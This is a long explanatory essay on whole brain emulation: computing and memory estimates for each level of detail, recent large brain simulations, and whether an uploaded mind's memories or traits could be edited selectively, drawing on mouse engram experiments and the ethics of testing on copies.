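For level 5, electrophysiology, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* divides the brain's 10¹¹ neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron. Updating a compartment once takes about 1,000 operations. Because spikes are brief, the estimate assumes 10,000 time steps a second, which gives 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² FLOPS. Each compartment has about 10 changing quantities, such as its voltage. Storing these at one byte each takes 10¹⁶ bytes, or 10,000 terabytes.

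| Level | Items to update | Operations per item per step | Steps per second | FLOPS | Storage (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
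| 7. Proteome | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ states | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10²¹ states and places | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |

The entries in the level 4 row multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOPS, not the printed total. That total would be right for 10¹⁴ connections, the low end of estimates for the human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom also describe the 1,000 operations at level 5 as the number needed per millisecond, not per time step, which would reduce that total to 10²¹. Neither discrepancy matters much, because the table spans 28 orders of magnitude and they offered its figures only as rough estimates.

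The computing load grows from level 6 to level 8 because the model tracks more in each of 10¹⁶ compartments. It follows 100 metabolites at level 6, 1,000 proteins and metabolites at level 7, and 10 states of each at level 8. At level 10 the load grows mainly because the time step is so short. Molecules move so quickly that the model has to update them every femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second.

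Simulating a body and its surroundings adds very little to the computing load. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 100 teraflops (a teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop) for a full muscle-by-muscle body and several hundred for a convincing virtual world. Together, these are less than a thousandth of the load at level 4.

### Newer estimates

Zanichelli and colleagues counted the operations for two kinds of model. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, while the other divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels and has synapses that weaken with use and recover. The State of Brain Emulation Report's website gives the requirements as 5 to 10 petaflops and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory for a mouse, and about 10 exaflops and 1 to 3 petabytes for a human.

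The human figure is a thousandth of the 10²² FLOPS that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for electrophysiology. Most of the difference comes from using five compartments per neuron instead of 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a realistic neuron might need hundreds, which would raise the computing needed in proportion. Both of their models also leave out neuromodulators, glia and long-term changes in synapses, so neither could form a lasting memory. Their estimates cover only the computing needed to run a model. Fitting it to data could take much more, but they found too few published figures to say how much.

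The full report estimates that simulating a mouse brain takes only about 0.1 petaflops, at least 50 times less than the website's figure. The two figures probably assume different ways of running the model. A time-based program updates every synapse at every step, typically 10,000 times a second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire four times a second, it updates each synapse 2,500 times less often, though each update takes more work. The savings shrink when many neurons fire at once, and the method suits Hodgkin–Huxley neurons badly because their state changes continuously. Intel's Hala Point, a machine built for event-driven models, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

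The fastest machine on the November 2026 TOP500 list is LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaflops (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026), about a fifth of the website's figure for a human brain. But the ranking uses 64-bit numbers, while Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit numbers, which many chips process several times faster. By 2025 the company xAI had assembled a cluster of 100,000 GPUs (chips that do many simple calculations at once). With 16-bit numbers, that cluster could in theory exceed 100 exaflops, ten times what the human model needs.

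### Memory and the links between chips

In practice, brain models run far below a machine's top speed. A single modern GPU could do the arithmetic for a mouse brain simulation that needs 0.1 petaflops, but the largest GPUs that Zanichelli and colleagues considered have only 288 gigabytes of memory. It takes four to seven of them to hold the model, and those GPUs have to keep exchanging spikes.

When a model neuron fires, the program looks up the neuron's list of synapses and adds a small number to each receiving neuron. Fetching the data takes much longer than these trivial additions, because the receiving neurons are scattered through memory, and many are on other nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer.

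Benchmarks show how much scattered data slows a supercomputer. The TOP500 list uses Linpack, a set of dense equations that keeps processors busy because the next piece of data is nearly always at hand. HPCG uses sparse equations with scattered data, and on it LineShine reaches just 22 petaflops, 1% of its Linpack speed. The American machine El Capitan, second on both lists, slows by about as much, from 1.809 exaflops on Linpack to 17.41 petaflops on HPCG (Ma, 2026, *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*).

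Brain models reach a similarly small share of peak speed. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. It sustained 24.44 petaflops, about 1.1% of those nodes' peak. If a spiking model needs 10¹⁸ FLOPS to run in real time, as the roadmap estimates, a machine sustaining 24.44 petaflops would take about 40 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

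Feng and colleagues also measured the traffic between processors. The average spike message was 357 bytes long, but the network works near full speed only with packets of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Messages of that size sent one at a time would use about 4% of the available capacity. A typical process also had to reach nearly 19,000 others. The team bundled messages going the same way. They also used the time a real spike takes to travel along an axon, since a spike due to arrive 70 steps later can cross the network while the processors work on something else. These changes made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard methods.

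The team saved memory by regenerating a neuron's synapses from a stored seed number each time the neuron fired, instead of storing the synapses. This works because the model draws its connections at random. In a smaller test, the method cut memory use to 22% of the original. An emulation of a particular person could not do this, because a seed number could not regenerate that person's scanned synapses.

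Processing speed is growing faster than the speed of moving data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, that makes processors about 59,000 times faster, memory 110 times faster and links 29 times faster.

### The largest simulations so far

These runs differ in what they simulate as well as in size.

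| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat cortex, Blue Brain Project (2024) | 4.2 million | 14.2 billion | Many compartments | – |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | Up to 32 times slower than life |
| Human cerebellum, K computer (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point neurons | 578 times slower |
| Whole human brain, 14,012 GPUs (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | 65–119 times slower |
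| Whole human brain, LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons | – |

The Blue Brain Project began before anyone had mapped a large piece of cortex. Its researchers filled a virtual volume of 36 cubic millimetres with neurons of 60 shapes and tuned their ion channels until they fired like real cells in a dish. They placed synapses wherever an axon passed close enough to a dendrite, then pruned them to match measured densities. The model reproduced several laboratory results, including the effects of silencing chosen neurons. But the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this method produces a cortex wired realistically only "in the statistical sense". The project never tested whether its circuit matched the wiring of any rat. As with the lobster circuit, very different settings could have produced the same activity.

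The University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, the Allen Institute and others ran the mouse simulation on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of the whole cortex at rest that tracks ion flows and voltage in many compartments of each neuron. The simulation used 145,728 nodes and reached an estimated 7.31 petaflops, about 2% of their peak. *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation* reports that each second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate. The model has less than a third of the estimated number of synapses in a real mouse neocortex, and it leaves out learning, neuromodulators and detailed input from the senses. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He thinks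 simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain are now technically feasible.

This run took 32 seconds at 7.31 petaflops to simulate each second, which is up to 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 26 billion per neuron. At that rate, simulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain in real time would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPS, a fifth of the roadmap's figure for level 5. A model of this kind might need even less, because about 69 billion of those neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of them are tiny cells that need few compartments. If LineShine also ran at 2% of its peak, it would need around 14 hours to simulate one second of brain activity.

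The human-scale runs avoid that extra computation by using point neurons. The cerebellum model, by Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues, reproduced resting firing rates and a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. The 2024 model, by Wenlian Lu and colleagues, took its large-scale wiring from brain scans of living people, which show bundles of fibres but no synapses. Lu and colleagues adjusted it to match functional MRI recordings, and its output correlated at 0.75 with the real signal across the cortex. That signal is an average over cubes of tissue 3 millimetres wide, so the match gives little information about individual neurons.

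Feng and colleagues also started from MRI scans, and assigned the connections between individual neurons at random. They compared a normal version of the model with one meant to represent epilepsy. They show firing patterns for 5,638 neurons in a patch of cortex that processes touch, but do not report how fast the model ran relative to real time. They left out learning because biologists don't have enough evidence to set its rules across a whole brain. None of the human-scale models contains the wiring of a particular person, so none could have tested whether a computer can preserve someone's memories.

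### Simulating a cell by its molecules

The most detailed simulation of an entire living cell is of the bacterium JCVI-syn3A, which biologists stripped down to 493 genes. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) models its cycle of about 100 minutes, from DNA copying to cell division. The simulation places molecules in three-dimensional space and includes the cell's metabolism and growth, but it does not follow individual atoms. R&D World reports that it averages the movements of individual molecules, and that simulated cells divided, on average, within two minutes of the time real cells take.

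Particle.news' *Researchers Deliver 4D Whole-Cell Simulation That Replicates Minimal Bacterium’s Full Life Cycle* reports that simulating the cell's 105-minute cycle took six days on two GPUs, one of which handled only the chromosome. That is about 82 times slower than real time.

To scale this up to a neuron, we can generously assume that the bacterium is a sphere half a micrometre wide, that the computing power needed grows in proportion to the volume of tissue, and that programmers can divide the work among any number of GPUs without losing speed. A human brain has about 14,000 cubic micrometres of tissue for each neuron, including the surrounding glia and blood vessels. That is about 200,000 times the volume of the bacterium, so one neuron's share would take 400,000 GPUs and still run 82 times slower than real time. A whole brain would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ GPUs at that speed, or nearly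 3 × 10¹⁸ to run in real time.

If each GPU does between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ operations a second, the real-time total is between 10³¹ and 10³³ FLOPS. That is above the roadmap's figure for level 9 and far below its figure for level 10, as expected for a model that averages molecular motion. The estimate is probably too low for a neuron, because the human genome has about 20,000 protein-coding genes and a synapse's chemistry is more complicated than a minimal bacterium's. Leaving out cell division could save some computation, since most neurons never divide.

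### What happened to the 2008 dates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough computing power for each level of detail. They based one set of dates on supercomputers, whose performance per dollar they assumed would improve tenfold every 3.7 years, and a more cautious set on ordinary computers, which improved tenfold every 6.4 years. With a billion dollars, the dates would be about 11 and 19 years earlier, respectively.

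| Level | $1 million: supercomputer trend | $1 million: ordinary computers | $1 billion: supercomputer trend | $1 billion: ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 2019 | 2042 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 2033 | 2068 | 2022 | 2049 |
| 6. Metabolome | 2044 | 2087 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 10. Single molecules | 2111 | 2201 | 2100 | 2182 |

The supercomputer trend was much too optimistic, since nobody could buy an exaflop for a million dollars in 2019. Machines costing about $600 million passed that speed in the 2020s, close to the cautious billion-dollar date of 2023. The other billion-dollar date that has passed, 2022 for electrophysiology, was far too early, as LineShine's Linpack speed is still about 4,500 times too low. The fastest machine in 2008 ran at 1.7 petaflops by the roadmap's figure, so top speeds have risen tenfold about every six years since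 then.

For a mouse, the same method gives a range of 2011 to 2030 for a billion-dollar project at level 5. The 2025 simulation on Fugaku falls within that range, although it covered only the cortex and did not run in real time.

The forecast for memory was less accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy 8,000 terabytes by 2019, but El Capitan, a machine in the $600 million class, has about 5,400 terabytes. They thought processing speed would be a more serious obstacle than storage. Since 2004 the leading machines have become about 42,000 times faster, but their memory capacity has grown only 540 times.

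### Which levels a computer could reach

Engineers can already run models at levels 3 and 4 with as many neurons as a human brain, though slower than real time. Reaching real time at level 4 seems to require better memory, faster links and event-driven software. Compartment models with a few segments per neuron should also fit on the largest machines. The full version of level 5, with 10,000 compartments per neuron, would just about fit in LineShine's 13 petabytes of memory, but running it in real time is much further off. If top speeds keep rising tenfold every six years, a machine with a peak of 10²² FLOPS would arrive around 2048, and one that could sustain that speed on a brain model perhaps a decade later.

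Levels 6 to 8 need between 4.5 million and 450 million times LineShine's speed. No law of physics rules that out, but it would take another 40 to 50 years of growth at the recent rate, and data would also have to reach processors fast enough to keep them busy. A simulation that ran a thousand times slower than real time would need only a thousandth of the speed, and it might be enough for research on a few seconds of activity. It would still need at least an exabyte of working memory, about 77 times LineShine's.

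At level 9, energy becomes a problem even for an ideal computer. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. If each operation erased only one bit, 10³⁰ operations a second would use 3 gigawatts, the output of a few large power stations. Real operations use far more energy than this.

No known path of hardware development leads to a level 10 emulation. Storing the state of every molecule would take about 20,000 times the world's digital storage in 2025. At the same minimum energy per operation, running the model would use more than 100,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Reversible computers, which in principle avoid erasing information, could use less energy per operation than this minimum, but nobody has built one that could do useful work near this scale.

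## Selectively editing an uploaded mind

A computer running an emulation would hold the whole state of a person's brain in its memory as trillions of numbers, and an operator could change any of them. The operator could pause the emulated mind without knowing how it works, but to remove a single fear, they would have to find out which numbers the fear depends on and what else depends on them.

### Kinds of change

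| Change | What the operator does | What the operator has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, pausing or changing speed | Saves the state, or runs the updates faster or slower | Nothing about the brain |
| Simulated drug | Changes one kind of number throughout the brain or in one region | What the drug does to its target molecule |
| Virtual brain interface | Feeds extra spikes into chosen nerve fibres | Roughly which fibres carry which signals |
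| Removing one memory | Changes selected synapses | Where the memory is, and what else uses those synapses |
| Changing a belief, value or trait | Changes an unknown mixture of synapses and other settings | How the brain produces the trait, and what depends on it |

In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a brain has a state and a rule for updating it. Copying duplicates the state, pausing stops the updates, and changing the speed changes how much real time each update takes. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson writes that the cost of running an emulation would be proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. He expects that emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time.

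These simple operations can sometimes replace an edit. Restoring last night's copy would remove the memory of a bad day, along with every other memory of that day. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives another example, taken from *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010). An operator could save an upload while it was rested and motivated, delete the running copy when it got tired, and start again from the saved one.

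Simulating a drug would change the mind itself, but the operator would need to know little about how that mind works. Many antidepressants block the protein that carries serotonin back into neurons, so an operator could imitate one by lowering a single uptake rate. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a review of Hanson's book, argues that such changes would be stronger and more versatile than real drugs, because an emulation has no body to suffer side effects and the operator could treat one small region of the brain. However, the model has to contain the drug's target, and some models don't. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues, for example, has no serotonin level to adjust. Antidepressants also usually take weeks to work, and researchers still disagree about why, so the model would need to include whatever slow changes occur in those weeks.

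A virtual brain interface would add signals at the edges of the brain, for instance by feeding a camera's output into the optic nerve. Cochlear implants suggest that these signals can be crude. A typical implant stimulates the hearing nerve through about 20 electrodes, in place of the thousands of sensory cells in a healthy ear, yet many deaf adults learn to follow speech with it. Their brains learn to interpret the new signals. An emulated brain could do the same, but only if its synapses changed with experience as real synapses do.

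Selective editing in the full sense means removing one memory or changing one value. Traits are likely to be harder to edit than memories. The memory of a car crash formed at a particular moment, so an experimenter can at least try to identify which cells were active then. A trait such as patience does not form at one moment, and it may depend on genes, neuromodulators and decades of habit, with no single engram to look for.

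### Why editing might be easy

The blog Cold Takes describes uploading as moving human minds into software, where people are used to having a great deal of control. Koene (2011) argues in more detail that an emulation would give researchers access to every operation behind a mind's functions, which would let them experiment and try gradual, tentative modifications.

Someone running an emulated mouse could record every spike from every neuron, which nobody can do in a living one. They could also set any synapse to any strength and repeat an experiment from exactly the same starting state. If a change went wrong, they would lose only the time it took to reload the saved copy. Slate Star Codex adds that researchers could run randomised trials on thousands of copies of one subject, and Sotala imagines a mind testing changes on "thousands or even millions of copies of itself".

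In a 2016 mailing-list exchange, preserved as Hanson (2016), *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Rafal Smigrodzki argued that human brains are modular and organise themselves from a fairly small number of principles, so most of the complexity in an adult brain comes from learning. On this view, an editor would need to know only the principles. As evidence, Smigrodzki noted that a brain–machine interface with a few hundred electrodes can move a limb while bypassing the spinal cord and several parts of the brain, which suggests that engineers can replace those parts without understanding every cell. Smigrodzki expected that an emulation with access to every cell's state could keep its most important memories and attitudes and "flush away cruft".

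### Why early emulations might be opaque

Hanson (1994) doubts most of this. *If Uploads Come First* compares uploading to porting, or moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port software without understanding it, if they understand the language it is written in. For a brain, the language is the behaviour of neurons and synapses. In *Singularity Rising*, the economist James Miller gives the example of software that imitates an old Atari games console. Once it works, it runs any Atari game, and its author never has to learn why a particular game has blue dots.

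Emulation looks feasible because it would copy a brain without requiring anyone to understand how it works, but selective editing requires that understanding. An editor could run the emulation to see what a given change does, but that would not show which change would produce the result they want. Building the emulation would not have given engineers a theory of memory that they could use for editing.

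Hanson concludes that emulations "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks", though his scenario includes a time when 1,000 useful tweaks are available. In 1994 he imagined changes like those made by psychoactive drugs, which experimenters would refine by testing them repeatedly from the same starting point. But he suspected that employers would seldom need to edit anybody, because human values vary so much that it would be easier to find people who already had the right ones and copy them.

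Hanson explains the opacity further in Overcoming Bias' *How Does Brain Code Differ?*. Programmers usually separate memory from processing, and a piece of data's address from its content, so they can delete a file without touching the program that reads it. Brains never evolved these separations. Because brain tissue takes up space and energy, there was also very little room to add more, so existing tissue was repeatedly reused and reorganised. He thinks the result is well organised but tangled, with dense connections everywhere, and therefore hard to modify one piece at a time.

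In the mailing-list exchange, Hanson compared the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as object code, the machine-readable form that programmers don't normally edit. He told Smigrodzki that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than typical software or whether all their parts use the same "language", and that one successful interface didn't show either.

Brain injuries suggest that each of them is partly right. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Afterwards Molaison could hardly form any lasting memories of events, but his intelligence and speech remained largely intact, and he could still learn new physical skills. So the brain does have separable systems, as Smigrodzki claimed. But the surgery removed a whole ability, along with some memories from earlier years, and no such cut could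 have removed the memory of one chosen event. Separable brain regions help with large, crude edits much more than with selective ones.

Hanson agrees that people may eventually learn enough about the brain's high-level organisation to modify uploads substantially, merge copies or split off parts of minds. Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations to be an ideal test bed for neuroscience. The period before people understand uploads that well might be short by an outside clock. Hanson expects the whole era of emulations to last a year or two, though many emulations would live through a thousand or more subjective years.

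### Engram experiments in mice

Neuroscientists have already selectively edited memories in living rodents, with tools far cruder than an emulator's. Many of these experiments rely on the fact that neurons turn on certain genes, including *c-fos*, after being very active. Researchers engineer mice so that this activity also makes the neurons produce a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the mice's food blocks this until researchers remove it, so only neurons active during a chosen period make the protein. Light from an optical fibre can later make those neurons fire or, with a different protein, keep them silent.

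A memory seems to use a small share of the cells in each brain region. A 2020 review by Sheena Josselyn and Susumu Tonegawa gives 2 to 6% for the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, and 10 to 20% for the lateral amygdala, which links sights and sounds to danger.

In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues tagged dentate gyrus cells while mice received shocks in one box, then put the mice in a different box that they had no reason to fear. When light activated the tagged cells, the mice froze, as frightened mice do. They froze roughly 15% of the time with light on one side of the brain and about a third of the time with light on both. Mice whose cells were tagged during a harmless experience did not show this response. In 2014 Christine Denny and colleagues silenced hippocampal cells that had been active during a shock, and the mice no longer showed the fear when they returned to the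 place where it had happened.

Jin-Hee Han, Josselyn and colleagues went further in 2009 by killing the cells. They first gave a random subset of neurons in the lateral amygdala extra CREB, a protein that makes a neuron more likely to join a new memory. After the mice had learnt to fear a tone, a toxin killed only those neurons. The mice stopped fearing the tone, and still did not fear it when the team tested them again days later. Killing a similar number of random neurons did not remove the fear. The mice that lost the fear could learn it again, so the region still worked. But the team could not identify everything else the dead cells had been doing.

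Experimenters can also create a false memory. In 2013 Ramirez, Liu and colleagues let mice explore box A and tagged the active cells in the dentate gyrus. The next day they put the mice in box B and gave them shocks while light reactivated the cells from box A. Back in box A, where nothing bad had happened, the mice froze more than control mice did. They did not freeze in a third, unfamiliar box. In box B, where the shocks had occurred, they froze less than the controls, and the researchers suggested that the two memories competed. The same procedure didn't work with tagged cells from CA1, another part of the hippocampus.

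### From cells to synapses

A neuron can take part in many memories, so an editor who kills or silences it may lose several. Changing only some of its synapses is more selective. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues trained rats to fear a flash of light that activated nerve fibres running from hearing areas to the amygdala. They removed the fear with slowly repeated light pulses, which weaken synapses, and restored it with rapid pulses, which strengthen them.

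In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues studied mice that had learnt to balance on a rotating rod, using a protein that collects in recently strengthened dendritic spines and shrinks them under blue light. Shrinking the spines that had grown during this training impaired the skill, but shrinking spines in the same area that had grown during a different task did not. Kareem Abdou and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2018 with mice that had learnt to fear two tones. Many of the same amygdala cells served both memories, yet weakening the synapses specific to one tone removed the fear of that tone and left the fear of the other.

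Abdou's experiment is probably the best evidence that selective editing is possible, since it erased one memory and left a neighbouring one intact. But other experiments show that editing one memory could easily damage another. Asim Rashid and colleagues reported in 2016 that when mice learnt two fears six hours apart, the memories shared many amygdala cells, and training the mice out of one fear also weakened the other. When the events were a day apart, the memories stayed separate.

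It is also hard to tell when a memory is gone. In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues reported that mice seemed to have forgotten their fear training after being given a drug that stopped them making new proteins. Their tagged cells lacked the usual strengthening of synapses. But shining light on those cells still made the mice freeze, which suggests that the pattern of connections had kept the memory even though ordinary cues no longer triggered it. Abdou and colleagues used a more thorough treatment and found that stimulating the inputs to the amygdala no longer revived the fear. An editor who tested only the response to ordinary cues might wrongly believe that an edit like Ryan's had erased the memory.

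The amygdala holds only part of a fear memory. In 2022, Dheeraj Roy, Tonegawa and colleagues looked for traces of one fear memory in 247 regions of the mouse brain and judged that 117 were likely to contain part of it. Reactivating cells in several regions at once produced stronger recall than reactivating cells in one.

These results count against the strongest reading of Hanson. The experimenters removed one memory without removing another, even though they had no general theory of how the amygdala computes. However, they knew where to look because they had created the memories themselves and marked the cells or synapses as each one formed. A scan of a middle-aged person's brain wouldn't include such marks.

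The experimenters also measured little beyond how long mice froze, in a few boxes, over days or weeks. The tags covered everything the animal had experienced during a period of hours or longer, and a mouse can't report that it has also forgotten something else, such as where it found food that morning.

### Removing a fear of dogs

Suppose a dog bit a woman when she was seven, and she had her brain scanned and uploaded as an adult. She wants to lose the fear of dogs she has had since the bite, but keep her knowledge of dogs, her memory of being bitten, and a sensible caution around strange animals. The operators save her state and work on copies.

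To find the cells, the operators show one set of copies films of dogs and another set films of cats and horses with similar movement and noise. They record every neuron in both sets and list those that respond differently. Most of these will have nothing to do with fear, since many neurons simply respond to dogs. So the operators silence groups of candidates, show the dog films again, and check for changes in the commands that would raise the heart rate or make the palms sweat.

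If a few cells controlled the fear, the operators could find them quickly by silencing half the candidates at a time and keeping whichever half mattered. Finding one cell among a million would take about 20 rounds. But if a million cells each contributed a little, silencing either half would reduce the fear somewhat, and the search would never narrow down. The mouse experiments suggest the second case is closer to the truth. The human lateral amygdala has very roughly 8 million neurons across both sides. If a fear uses 10 to 20% of them, as in mice, the operators have about 0.8 to 1.6 million cells to consider in that region alone.

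At 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, those cells have between 0.8 and 16 billion synapses. Testing each synapse on one copy for a minute would take at least 1,500 years, and changing a single synapse would probably make no visible difference anyway. A synapse's present strength doesn't reveal its history either. It is roughly a sum:

w = w₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

Here *w₀* is the synapse's starting strength, and each *Δ* is a change left by one experience. The scan gives only the total, *w*. To undo the dog bite, the operators need the *Δ* it caused, but infinitely many combinations of *w₀* and the changes add up to the same *w*. In a real synapse, earlier changes also affect later ones, so the total isn't even a simple sum.

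There are two ways around this. First, if the woman had been bitten after her upload, the operators could compare saved states from before and after the bite and find every synapse that had changed. This record would be far better than any tag in a mouse, but it would include changes from everything else that happened in those minutes, and her later memories would have built on the memory of the bite.

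Calculus can help somewhat with older memories. If a model's equations are smooth, a program can work backwards from an output, such as the signal to the heart, and calculate how a slight change to each synapse would affect it. This takes only a few times as much computing as an ordinary run, however many synapses there are. Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model of the fly's visual system this way. The operators could rank all the synapses by their effect on the fear, rank them again by their effect on other responses, and change those that mattered only for the fear. Smigrodzki's side of the argument is strongest here, because the operators don't have to know what any synapse means. But spikes are abrupt, so the program has to approximate them, and the calculation becomes unreliable over long runs in a chaotic network. The method also protects only the other responses the operators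 thought to include.

The operators then have to decide how much to change. They don't know how strong each synapse was before the bite, so they might weaken the chosen synapses in small steps until a copy watches the dog films calmly. Ryan's result suggests that the fear could still be there and that a cue they didn't try could trigger it. To check, they could stimulate the original cells directly, as he did with light.

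They could also give a copy exposure therapy, in which she meets gentle dogs in a virtual park until the fear fades. This uses the brain's own learning rules, so nobody has to map the memory or choose which synapses to change. But exposure therapy generally adds a new memory of safety on top of the old fear, and the fear can return later or in a new place.

Checking the rest of her would take longest. Landauer estimated that a person remembers about 10⁹ bits. Covering them with one yes-or-no question per second would take 32 years, or about 12 days if the operators divided the questions among 1,000 copies. They would still have to know what to ask, and many of the answers exist only in her memory. They could ask the unedited copy the same questions and compare, which is an advantage over brain surgery, where no untouched version of the patient remains. But some losses wouldn't show up in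 her answers. She might become a little less protective of her children around animals, and nobody would notice until an animal endangered them.

### More detail, more numbers

A more detailed emulation wouldn't solve the editor's problem. By the roadmap's figures, a model that tracks proteins stores about 1,250 times as much state as a spiking model. Each added number is a physical quantity, such as the concentration of an enzyme in one compartment, with no label connecting it to dogs.

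A more detailed emulation could be harder to edit selectively. In a simple spiking model, a single number might hold everything a synapse contributes to a memory, so changing it would permanently change that contribution. In a more detailed model, a synapse's strength depends on receptors and on groups of proteins that maintain it, like the one that Hsieh and colleagues disrupted in mice. If an editor removed receptors but left the protein group alone, the synapse might return to its earlier strength within days. The editor would also have to understand how the proteins maintain strength, or change both without knowing whether the edit would last.

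The opposite is true for crude edits. A model without serotonin can't show the effect of an antidepressant, and each added receptor or channel gives the operator something else to adjust. So more detailed emulations would probably add to Hanson's list of tweaks long before they made it possible to remove a single memory.

### What copies could and couldn't find out

Trial and error works best when there are few things to adjust and a clear measure of success. With 200 neuromodulators and ten doses of each, an operator could test each change on its own in 2,000 runs. Testing every pair would take about 2 million runs, which is a lot but conceivable if computing is cheap. Nobody could search all the possible combinations of changes to a billion synapses this way.

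Each trial also needs many copies. If an edited copy and an unedited one start from the same state and receive the same simulated noise, any difference between them comes from the edit. But in a chaotic brain even a harmless change would soon send the two histories apart. The operators have to ask whether the edited copies differ from the others on average, which is an ordinary statistical question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

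n = 16 / d²

copies. A large effect of one standard deviation needs 16 copies in each group. A subtle one of a tenth of a standard deviation needs 1,600, or 3,200 in total. If a human emulation needs 10 exaflops, a cluster that could run ten at once in real time would take 13 days to give 3,200 copies an hour of testing each. And if the operators ran 1,000 different tests at the 5% threshold, about 50 would seem to show side effects by chance, so they would need a stricter threshold and still more copies.

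Sotala accepts that edits could cause unforeseen long-term problems, and suggests intensive testing over an extended period. An edit that causes depression after ten years would take ten years of the copy's own life to detect, and only hardware much faster than today's could shorten the researchers' wait.

A high test score would also not prove that an edit had worked. Suppose the operators try 10,000 changes and keep the one whose copy scores best. Some of that score will be luck, and some may come from a change that helps only with the tests. Fresh tests on fresh copies would expose the luck, but they would be less likely to reveal that the mind had lost something no test covers. Miller points out that evolution never had a chance to protect brains from the alterations that porting might introduce, and the same is true of deliberate edits. Brains often survive strokes and the loss of large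 pieces of tissue, which gives some hope that they could tolerate small random damage, but nobody knows how they would respond to a precise change in one type of receptor throughout the cortex.

Changes to motivation are especially awkward because the edited mind helps judge the result. Sotala describes an upload that removes its grief about dead friends by giving itself the delusion that they are alive. It may then no longer want to correct the delusion. Keeping an unedited copy would help, as long as that copy has the final say on the edit.

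### If the copies have minds

Anyone who plans to learn by trial and error has to decide how to treat the copies before knowing whether they are conscious. Sandberg (2016), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging how we treat emulated animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge quotes his advice to "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties". In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he argues that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse.

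On that assumption, the search for the dog fear looks much worse. Thousands of copies of the woman, some of them with damaged minds, would watch frightening films, and the operators would delete nearly all of them afterwards. The publisher's summary of Sandberg's paper, *Can software suffer?*, lists among the unresolved questions what happens if someone "kills" one version and leaves others running. Hanson expects that emulations would regard ending a short-lived copy as closer to forgetting than to death. Emulations who had chosen such a life might see it that way, but the idea would be less comforting to a copy who wakes up with half of her amygdala silenced. The original may have agreed to the tests, and the copy remembers agreeing, but the copy could still change her mind.

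Hanson wrote that experimenters might combine crude modifications, "or even torture", with repeated runs from the same starting point to change people's values. He didn't advocate it, but thought someone would probably do it if it worked. Slate Star Codex presents employers controlling the reward centres of the emulations they employ as a greater concern. That would be among the easier edits, because researchers have known since the 1950s that rats will repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains.

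Operators could reduce the harm by emulating only the amygdala and its inputs, or by practising on emulated mice. An isolated amygdala could help them find synapses that drive the fear, but they would have to emulate the woman's whole brain to check whether she still remembered her childhood.

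## Reading and rebuilding tissue at molecular scale

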